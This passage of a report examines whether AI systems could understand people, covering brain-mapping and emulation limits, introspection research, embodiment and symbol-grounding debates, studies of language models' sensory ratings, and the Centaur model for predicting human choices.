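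A complete map of a nervous system's wiring is called a connectome. Researchers have finished connectomes for only a few small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All of it, by 1986 |
| Fruit fly, adult | 139,255 in the brain of a female | The whole brain, in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, in 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | Small fragments |

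The mouse sample came from the MICrONS project, whose team recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The cubic millimetre, roughly a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, contained more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. In 2026 researchers also mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which contain over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

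Brain mapping is getting cheaper but remains expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that having people check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's.

An emulation also needs more than wiring data. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, nobody has yet recorded the activity of any organism's full brain at single-cell resolution, and the data are incomplete even for the worm. The summary says the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. It also says emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli,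 Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed while a model of a fly's brain flickered beside it. The company's chief executive claimed, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or got dust on its antennae, the software activated the matching sensory neurons in a simplified model of the brain. After the model had run for 15 milliseconds, the software read the activity of a few output neurons that Eon's engineers had picked by hand, and translated it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, which other researchers had already trained, moved the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve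 cord do that work, and Eon simulated none of them. The essay's most damaging point is that the video would have looked much the same if Eon had replaced the brain model with a short script: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk.

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made the point by connecting a simulation based on the roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and training the combination to walk. It learned to do so, although worms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports the result and quotes Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceding that the company's fly is not a "full blown copy".

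The release of the male fly's connectome led to another round of videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track of the game and made little use of what it saw. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

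### Why a wiring diagram does not give behaviour

Wiring carries a lot of information. In 2024, Shiu and other researchers built the brain model that Eon later used, reducing every neuron to a very simple unit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond. The model also helped them identify pathways for feeding and grooming.

But a connectome shows only which neurons connect, not how each neuron responds to its inputs or which chemicals in the tissue are changing those responses. The AgRP neurons, for example, have much the same connections before and after a meal, even though their activity changes.

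The clearest example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces the rhythms of a crab's or lobster's stomach. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience reporting that researchers have known the cluster's wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how even small parts of it work. He adds that he hasn't checked the book's references. One reason for the difficulty is that a model can produce the right rhythm even if its connection strengths and cell properties differ from the animal's. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, varying both. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different settings.

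A single neuron is complicated too. A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how many layers of such units it takes to imitate one neuron from a rat's cortex. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed simulation of the neuron would respond to random inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a single hidden layer was enough.

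Multiplying that result by the human brain's 86 billion neurons may overestimate how hard the brain is to emulate, because the brain may not depend on every millisecond of what each neuron does. But the researchers were imitating a simulation, and a living neuron may do things that the simulation left out, which would make emulation harder. Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation can safely omit.

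In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what neuroscientists could learn if they had all the data, using a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, with about 3,500 transistors, and treated three games as its behaviours. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip.

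One method was to disable the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling some of them stopped *Donkey Kong* from running but not the other games. Those transistors perform basic operations, such as parts of addition, that have no special connection with the game, but a neuroscientist could have wrongly concluded that they were specific to it. The other methods also found real patterns in the data, but none of them revealed how the chip works.

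The study shows that researchers can have all the data about a system without understanding it. Someone who ran a perfect emulation of the man in the kitchen could watch it say "I'm fine", inspect every neuron involved and still not know which ones mattered or why. Brains differ from microprocessors, though, and damage to a brain often does affect particular abilities, as it did with SM and with the Huntington's patients who had trouble recognising disgust. Better-chosen tasks might also have revealed more about the chip.

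### Building a mind and understanding one

Byrnes thinks the difficulty of understanding brains doesn't mean that machines as capable as people must be centuries away, because building a system that does what a brain does is far easier than finding out how the brain does it. Researchers have failed for decades to work out how those thirty neurons in the lobster produce a rhythm, but a programmer can produce one with a single line of code.

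Byrnes argues that any circuit that does something useful works by exploiting some regularity in the world, so people should be able to understand the useful part and write a program for it. The mechanism can be far messier than the job it does, because evolution can use any physical side effect that happens to help. Byrnes compares this with a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit did its task, but apparently by relying on electrical quirks, and it behaved differently on another chip of the same model.

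Byrnes therefore reaches the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system. A theory of intelligence has definite abilities to explain, including holding conversations and inventing things. Any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident, or might help it survive a situation that comes up once in five generations, and nobody could easily tell which.

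He calls his view of how soon this will lead to AGI a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists disagree. Large language models have since given the general idea some support, because engineers built them without first working out how the brain produces language.

But Byrnes is much less confident that the argument applies to the hypothalamus and brainstem. He can imagine an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others, with no tidy explanation of what it is for. So his argument is weakest for the mechanisms that premise 1 is about. It also gives developers little reason to study those mechanisms. He expects developers to build AGI first and try to work out human social drives later, if at all.

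An AGI might then take over the research, but it could not produce the missing model by reasoning alone. If the main shortage is data, someone still has to slice tissue and record living cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* warns that physical limits will probably force researchers to extrapolate from partial recordings of larger brains, and that ethical constraints grow as well.

### What people know about their own minds

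People often don't know why they do things, and they don't notice that they don't know. This limits what we can learn by asking them, although asking would take much less work.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table and picked the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers cited qualities such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

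Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people can't observe the processes that produce a judgement, so they explain it with a plausible theory of why someone would make it. They did not claim that people are ignorant of their own feelings or plans. The stockings are an imperfect example, because the shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and liked the last one best. In that case, a woman who denied that position mattered was partly right.

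In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising features that the woman they had chosen did not have. The researchers call this "choice blindness".

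People may not care much about a stranger's face, so in 2012 the same group tested moral opinions. Participants rated statements in a survey, and the experimenters secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

This is a problem for interpretive understanding, which relies heavily on the reasons people give. An AI trained on human writing has learned from a vast number of these explanations, and some unknown share of them are wrong in the same way. They are still useful, because people are influenced by their own explanations. When Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces again, the participants tended to prefer the ones they had been tricked into defending. An observer who believed their explanations would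 have misunderstood their first choice but often predicted the next one correctly.

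## Bodily experience and the meaning of human words

An AI trained on human writing has read many complaints about burned hands but has never had a hand. Premise 2 is about full understanding. Whether an AI needs a human body, or at least a model of one, just to grasp what people mean is a separate question. If it doesn't, it might understand the man's "I'm fine" as well as his guests do, even if it knows nothing about his nerves.

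### Naming a breakfast cereal

In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agreed with Alan Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that only a machine that had experienced the world as humans do could pass.

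French starts from the claim that people build up a network of mostly unconscious associations over a lifetime, and that this network depends on their senses and even on where their sense organs are. His second premise is that ordinary-looking questions, which he calls "subcognitive", can reveal the network. One example is how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, from 0 to 10. French thinks it would be awful, because "flug" brings to mind "thug" and "ugly", while "blogs" brings to mind "blob" and "bog". He thinks "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear, though it begins the same way, because it also brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly". An interrogator could put 50 or 100 of these questions to a sample of people the day before the test, then see which candidate came closer to their average.

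French's last premise is that a machine could get the right associations only by living as we do. Nobody could program them all in, because people can make up a practically endless number of words. The organisers could not ban subcognitive questions either, because ordinary questions can also expose the machine. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in them, yet most people can rate dry leaves as a hiding place. French imagines someone exactly like us except that his eyes are on his knees. His experience of bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways would be so different that enough questions would give him away. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French wrote that a machine would need a body essentially identical to a human one.

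The last premise is the weakest, because a machine can also pick up associations from text. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) tested this with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, Turney took the pages that mentioned both "bear" and "teddy" and calculated the share on which a word starting with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "bear". He did much the same for a glamorous actress and for an accountant in a film, then rescaled the results to run from 1 to 10. The actress got 1, the accountant 2 and the bear 10, which is the order French would have chosen.

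That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the actress's score came from a single page and the accountant's from four, and the search pattern would also have matched "Fluffy". French himself, though, thought that "Flugly" suited a bear partly because it sounds like "fluffy". French and Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that Turney's program failed on other simple questions because it ignored context and the relations between words. They may well have been right about the program, but a modern language model learns much more than which words appear near each other.

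A text model may have trouble with the sound of a word like "Flugblogs". In *A blind spot for large language models*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023) point out that such a model receives text as numbers standing for tokens, without the sounds of syllables or the shapes of letters. They found that the ChatGPT of the time struggled with palindromes. A text model can learn that "flug" rhymes with "thug" only indirectly, from spelling, poems and what people write about pronunciation.

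In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test in Turing's original form with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real person. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 was picked in 56%. Without those instructions, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama 3.1. The rate for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%.

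Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies for exposing the machines, though it should have worked if a body were essential to talking like a person. Interrogators did better by saying something bizarre or by trying well-known tricks for making a model ignore its instructions. However, the interrogators had no list of subcognitive questions or set of human averages, and half the games had no more than eight messages. The experiment makes it hard to believe that a machine without a body must give itself away in casual conversation, but French described a much more rigorous test. Studies that compare how people and models rate words come closer to it.

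Even a machine that failed French's test might understand people perfectly well. A Japanese visitor to Britain might rate cereal names quite differently from her hosts and still know what they mean when they offer her breakfast. French probably wouldn't object, since he wanted to show that the Turing test detects human intelligence, not intelligence in general. He compares it to certifying aircraft by whether they look like seagulls on a radar screen, a test that helicopters would fail. An argument about understanding would need the further premise that anyone whose associations measurably differ from ours doesn't grasp what we mean, and the visitor is a counterexample to that.

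### Warm friends and rising prices

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson gave a different reason to think that meaning depends on the body. People learn some concepts directly, by standing up, feeling warm or grasping things. They then use these concepts to think about more abstract things, as when they say that prices rise, a friend is warm or a student grasps an idea. If bodily experience is part of what the abstract words mean, a machine without that experience is missing part of their meaning.

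The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied a similar thought to ordinary objects. Knowing what a chair is involves knowing how people sit, which depends on their getting tired and having knees that bend. He doubted that anyone could write all this down as a list of facts. Yet he also thought a machine could win at Turing's game by competing only in the "disembodied areas of human behavior", to which French replied that there are no such areas.

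The dispute is over whether the way people learn a word becomes part of its meaning. Many children learn "seven" by counting on their fingers, but fingers are not part of the meaning of "seven". Those who think bodily experience is part of meaning cite a 2004 study by Olaf Hauk and colleagues, which found that reading a word like "kick" activates parts of the brain that control movement. But, as with mirror neurons, this is a correlation, and the movement areas may respond after the reader has understood the word.

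It is also unclear how much of the relevant experience has to come from a human body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* separates facts about the body, such as being left-handed, from facts about the situation and regularities in the environment, such as gravity. A robot on wheels can learn that things fall without having a human body.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so at least some words must get their meaning from something other than words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed that people connect some words directly to things they can see and handle, and learn the rest through language. For example, someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can learn what a zebra is from one sentence.

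On this view, ChatGPT should have done badly, since it had only the dictionary. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says he is surprised by how well it does. He still denies that it understands anything, but offers six "hunches" about what could be helping it. One is that the people who wrote its training text had already connected their words to the world, so the text carries traces of what they saw and did. Another is that sentences, unlike single words, may resemble what they describe once there are enough of them. The word "cat" looks nothing like a cat, but the ways millions of sentences relate cats to mice, laps and curtains may mirror how those things are related in life. The other four are the circularity of definitions, the close match between producing and understanding language, the tendency of neural networks to sharpen the boundaries between categories, as human perception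 does, and a conjecture by Noam Chomsky about the laws of thought.

Harnad does not claim to have tested these ideas. They would explain how a model could use words correctly without direct grounding. If a model does so consistently enough, it becomes harder to say what interpretive understanding it lacks. Harnad answers partly that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that ChatGPT feels nothing. But in this report's terms, that is a claim about the machine's own experience, and a system might correctly say what a person believes and wants without feeling anything.

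Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, agree that words get their meaning from experience but don't think the experience has to be biological. They imagine a program that exactly simulates someone who speaks Chinese, including everything she has learned. They think words could mean something to the program because of this simulated past. This would be little help to developers, who have no such simulation, but it suggests that the body matters because of what people learn through it.

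People born blind show how much language can teach about colour. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups judged, for example, that two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two cars.

This is good evidence that a person can do without one sense, but weaker evidence about a machine with no senses, because blind people can still touch, smell and peel a banana, and they have the same drives as everyone else.

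### Bennett's conditions for shared meaning

In *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) builds on Paul Grice's theory of meaning and tries to specify what two minds must have in common to mean the same thing. According to Grice, a speaker means something if she intends her listener to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because he has recognised the intention.

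Bennett starts with a set Φ of possible states of the world. A *declarative program* is a function that returns true or false for each state. A *vocabulary* *v* is a finite set of these programs. It represents the brain, body and local surroundings with which an organism thinks and acts. A *statement* is any set of programs from *v* that can all be true in the same state. The *extension* of a statement *a*, written Z(*a*), is the set of all statements that contain *a*, and the extension of a set of statements is the union of its members' extensions.

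A *task* α consists of three sets, ⟨S, D, M⟩. S contains the situations in which the task comes up, each of which is a statement. Any statement in Z(S) is a possible decision, and D contains the correct ones. M contains the *models*, the statements *l* that pick out exactly the correct decisions, so that Z(S) ∩ Z(*l*) = D.

Bennett then treats every task as a *symbol*, borrowing the idea from the philosopher Charles Peirce. A situation in S is the sign, a decision in D is the effect on whoever perceives the sign, and a model in M is the *interpretant* that links them. When the sign is the word "pain", the effect may include some of the bodily activity that accompanies pain.

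An *organism* has five parts: a vocabulary, experiences, symbols, preferences and feelings. Its experiences are tasks from its own history of decisions, and it can have a symbol only if that symbol shares an interpretant with at least one of those experiences. Its preferences, which come from its feelings, assign a number to each symbol. The organism interprets a situation with the symbol it most prefers among those that fit.

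Two symbols are *roughly equivalent* if the feelings, experiences and preferences that go with them are in some sense the same for both organisms. Suppose organism *k* makes a decision that changes what organism *o* does. By that decision, *k* means the symbol α if and only if *k* intends *o* to interpret the situation with a symbol roughly equivalent to α, intends *o* to recognise this intention, and intends the first to happen on the basis of the second. The last part assumes that *k* means to cooperate. Bennett lists five conditions for comprehending meaning:

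1. The organisms can affect one another.
2. They have similar feelings.
3. They have similar experiences, so that each has symbols roughly equivalent to the other's.
4. They have similar preferences, which help each to infer the other's intent correctly.
5. They are "reasonably performant", which means roughly that they are as rational as natural selection requires.

He concludes that language models neither understand what we say nor mean anything themselves, because they have no feelings to drive them and therefore no symbols roughly equivalent to ours. He also thinks they learn many narrow representations where one general one would do. His example is a Bing chatbot that, in February 2023, mistook one man with several hobbies for several men with the same name, but this is weak evidence about current systems.

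Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama have also proposed a way to build machines that could meet the conditions. They call it the *mirror symbol hypothesis*. The machine would use the same interpretant when it does something and when it watches someone else do it. If its feelings depend on the interpretant, seeing a man grab a hot pan would produce something like the feeling of grabbing one. The machine would also need to keep track of whose hand it was. They took the idea from mirror neurons, but engineers could use it whether or not human brains work this way.

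Bennett assumes that somebody can measure how similar two symbols are and choose a threshold for "roughly equivalent", but he doesn't say how to do either. If the threshold is high, a person born unable to feel pain doesn't understand the word "burn", and if it is low, a language model might understand it.

Bennett's organisms also need similar preferences because of how they interpret each other. To infer what *k* wants, *o* looks among the goals that *o* itself would prefer and picks the most general one that explains what *k* did. This is a mathematical version of simulation theory. An observer who had learned *k*'s preferences from a long record of *k*'s behaviour would not need to share them. Bennett himself allows that people might one day reverse-engineer human feelings, and that reward functions could simulate them. So even on his account, an AI would need a good model of what people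 feel, but not a biological body.

### What models learn about the senses from text

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests using experiments to find out whether grounding matters. If systems with and without grounding represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think it does.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave three GPT models written descriptions of pairs of colours, sounds or tastes and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three examples of human ratings. The researchers correlated the models' average ratings with people's. A correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

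The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colour, but only 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes an oboe sound different from a flute. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the correlation between two halves of the human group was only 0.46. The researchers could use the ratings to reconstruct the colour wheel and a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4 also divided the blues differently in Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue.

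A model that had never seen red could therefore correctly place red among the other colours. But the three best results were for qualities that are easy to express as numbers. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue to mix, and doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave, so the models may have been reasoning about the numbers, using what people have written about colour and music. The models did much worse on taste and timbre, which are harder to put into numbers.

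Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested far more words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Large groups of people had already rated about 4,442 words on questions such as how exciting a flower is and how much one experiences it by smell or through movements of the torso. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions. The task is close to French's rating game, but uses ordinary words instead of "Flugblogs".

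The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

| Kind of question | Comparisons (four models) | No sign that the model agreed less | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement, such as emotion | 28 | 16 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 | 2 of 5 |

Every success on the senses and on movement came from GPT-4, so the gap partly depends on how good the model is. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models gave more human-like ratings, but all of them still differed from people more than people differed from each other. Extra training may also help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings considerably improved the models' remaining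 ratings. This suggests that the knowledge can come from more than having a body, although the human ratings are themselves reports of bodily experience.

All these models are old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". The models rated 751 nouns on 14 questions about the senses, movement, emotion and so on. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings. The researchers estimate that the correlation between two groups of people would be 0.89. Larger models did better.

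In a less structured task, the researchers gave the models an abstract word, asked for four things that came to mind, and sorted the answers into kinds, such as bodily experience, emotion and word association. The best correlation on this task was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 for people, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more associated words and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled each other much more than they resembled people. A second experiment with different words and categories produced nearly the same gap.

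The figure of 0.97 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it compares the averages of two groups, and one person's list would match the average less well. The human answers in the first experiment also came from a study of German words, whereas the models worked in English. A model trained to be a helpful assistant may also treat a request for associations as a request for a definition. Even so, French seems to have been partly right, because an interrogator with enough questions and a table of human averages could probably still identify the machine.

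Together, the two tasks suggest that the models encode a lot about how abstract words relate to feelings, but don't bring it up unprompted as people do. This could matter when a man in the kitchen says "I'm fine", because nobody there will ask an AI to rate how embarrassed he is. The AI would have to consider his embarrassment without being asked, and lists of associations are a poor test of whether it would do so in conversation.

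A model seems able to learn enough from text to understand most of what people say. It can learn that burns hurt, that guests make people self-conscious, and that "I'm fine" often ends a conversation. It can learn less about smells, tastes and above all movement, which people seldom describe because everyone they talk to has a body. If the man says the next morning that his hand feels tight when he makes a fist, a model may know that healing skin tightens but have little idea which movements he will now avoid.

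Training on images might fill some of these gaps, but the evidence conflicts. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on both images and text gave more human-like answers about vision, and even about touch. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was also trained on images, improved on earlier models, but the improvement was no larger for colour than for pitch. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the images, because the models also differed in other ways, including the amount of training text. The newer models in the 2026 experiments still produced too few feelings, although many of them can process images.

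A robot's experience would be most likely to help with movement, but none of these studies included a model trained on such experience. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, give one of them a robot's record of reaching, gripping and dropping things, and ask both the questions about movement. If the copy with the robot's record did much better, that would support the embodied view, though the robot's body might still be very unlike ours.

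## Predicting people without simulating their brains

A robot that had handled a thousand objects would still know nothing about the nerves and hormones of the people around it. If premise 2 is right, it could not fully understand those people without a model of such mechanisms. But for many purposes, an AI could manage without that model if it could predict people from their beliefs, habits and circumstances, and those uses would not have to wait for brain emulation.

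### Running for a train

One of the guests is finishing a coffee at the station on her way to the dinner. Her train leaves in four minutes, at 18:10, and the platform is a five-minute walk away. The next train would make her an hour late, so she has to decide whether to run.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which we can apply to the brain of a woman deciding whether to run for a train. An explanation at the *computational level* describes the problem she is solving and why her answer makes sense. She should run if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is how much running improves her chance of catching the train, *V* is how much she values being on time, and *c* is how much she wants to avoid running. An explanation at the *algorithmic level* describes the steps she follows. She might estimate all three quantities, or she might follow a rule such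 as "run if the next train is more than half an hour away". She would run today under either procedure, but with a sprained ankle she would run only if she was following the rule, because it ignores *c*. An explanation at the *implementational level* describes how her brain cells carry out the steps.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, because different procedures can solve the same problem and different machines can carry out the same procedure. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. But he also thought complete understanding required all three levels, so he would probably have accepted premise 2.

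Daniel Dennett's three "stances" are ways of predicting what a thing will do rather than levels of explaining it. From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of nature to what the thing is made of. If the guest slips on a wet floor, he can predict her fall much as he would predict a suitcase's. From the *design stance*, he assumes that a thing will do what engineers or evolution shaped it to do. He can predict that she will turn her head at a sudden whistle without knowing which circuit turns it. From the *intentional stance*, he treats her as a rational agent, works out what she probably believes and wants, and predicts that she will act accordingly. She wants to be on time and believes that only the 18:10 will get her there, so he predicts that she will run.

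A being that tracked every atom in the station could, in principle, make the same prediction from the physical stance, but Dennett argued that it would still miss a real pattern. If the guest found the platform closed, she might take a taxi or ring her host for a lift. These actions have almost nothing in common physically, but an observer who knows what she wants can see that each would get her to the dinner.

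A higher-level model can therefore be good enough without the level below if the details it leaves out don't affect the answer. Countless arrangements of neurons would lead the guest to run, and an observer predicting only whether she will run doesn't need to know which one she has. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a hot-air balloonist would find a description of every atom of gas in the balloon useless and distracting.

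### A model that people get for free

An observer who takes the intentional stance still has a lot to fill in. He can't work out by pure reason that the guest dreads walking in late, or that she will turn back for the flowers she left on the table. People infer such things easily. A defender of premise 2 can reply that people can do this without neuroscience only because they share her mechanisms and can use their own minds as the model, as simulation theorists say. On this view, an AI has no such model and would have to build one.

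This reply undermines the argument that an AI can ignore the mechanisms because people always have. But it doesn't show that the AI's substitute has to be a model of the mechanisms. The AI could learn from data that people who are late for dinner usually run and seldom abandon flowers. Humans already learn this way when their own minds are no help, as when a doctor learns from patients' records what an unfamiliar drug does. An AI can draw on records of far more people than anyone could meet in a lifetime, which might compensate for its lack of shared biology.

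### Can mathematics model a person?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) deny that any amount of data would be enough. They argue that a human being is a complex system, which mathematics can model only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that AGI is impossible, because computers can only run mathematical models.

Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument relies on the fact that a model's average error on its training examples is a good guide to its future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution. They think people and their surroundings keep producing cases from outside that distribution, so a low error so far doesn't guarantee accurate predictions later.

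They illustrate part of the problem with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But if a player wins as often as she loses, her wealth is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. Nearly everyone ends up poor, while a few very lucky players raise the average. A process is called *non-ergodic* when the average over many cases differs from what happens to one case over time.

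The gamble shows why a fact about the average person shouldn't be treated as a fact about any particular person. But the calculation above does model an individual player, so the gamble doesn't show that this is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too regular to represent real complex systems. Their case therefore depends on the claim that human behaviour lacks the recurring patterns a model would need, but people have fairly regular habits in everyday activities such as eating dinner and catching trains.

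Rapaport, replying to an earlier book of theirs, distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no possible mathematics could. He thinks they assert the second but support only the first. He contrasts this with the halting problem, where Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. More importantly for predicting people, he asks why the model has to be perfect. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in human heads, and people can still drive and hold conversations.

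Landgrebe and Smith's answer to this, which Rapaport quotes from their book, is that even an approximate model of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. But their own comparison in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) is with a weather forecast, which they call a partial emulation of the weather. A forecast's errors do grow quickly, but it is still good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. Similarly, an AI might predict that the guest will run for her train without knowing whether she and her host will be friends in ten years, which they don't know either.

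### Centaur

The evidence about AI prediction is easy to misread because a system that predicts a group's average behavior might not be able to predict what any one member will do, and a system that can predict both might still not explain why people act as they do.

The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model from Meta, on the written records of 160 psychology experiments. The 60,092 participants had made over 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines with unknown odds to play. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants from training and tested whether Centaur could predict each of their choices from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

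The researchers scored each model with the same −log *p* penalty that developers use in pre-training, averaged over the choices people made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. It also beat Llama when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one experiment with magic carpets, added a third slot machine to another, or asked logic questions unlike anything in the extra training.

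This is good evidence that an AI can predict people's choices without a model of their neurons, and can do it better than theories that psychologists designed for the purpose. The improvement is modest, though, and choosing between slot machines is much simpler than most of what people do.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. A model that always predicts a player will stick with the same machine will be right most of the time, but if it played by that rule, it would never switch. The researchers let Centaur play by itself in a game where one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 turns. People and animals usually switch within several turns of the swap. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs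 it never switched. It also made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data.

The two groups disagree about another slot-machine game, the "horizon task". Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, scored about the same as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored the unfamiliar machine to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't adjust to the number of turns remaining. Both could be right, since they measured different things, but the second result matters more for reproducing how people play.

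In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. People know roughly where the human memory limit lies because they share it, but an AI has to learn to imitate a limit it doesn't have. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that the model doesn't really understand the experiments' instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, however, they tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best when the context was intact.

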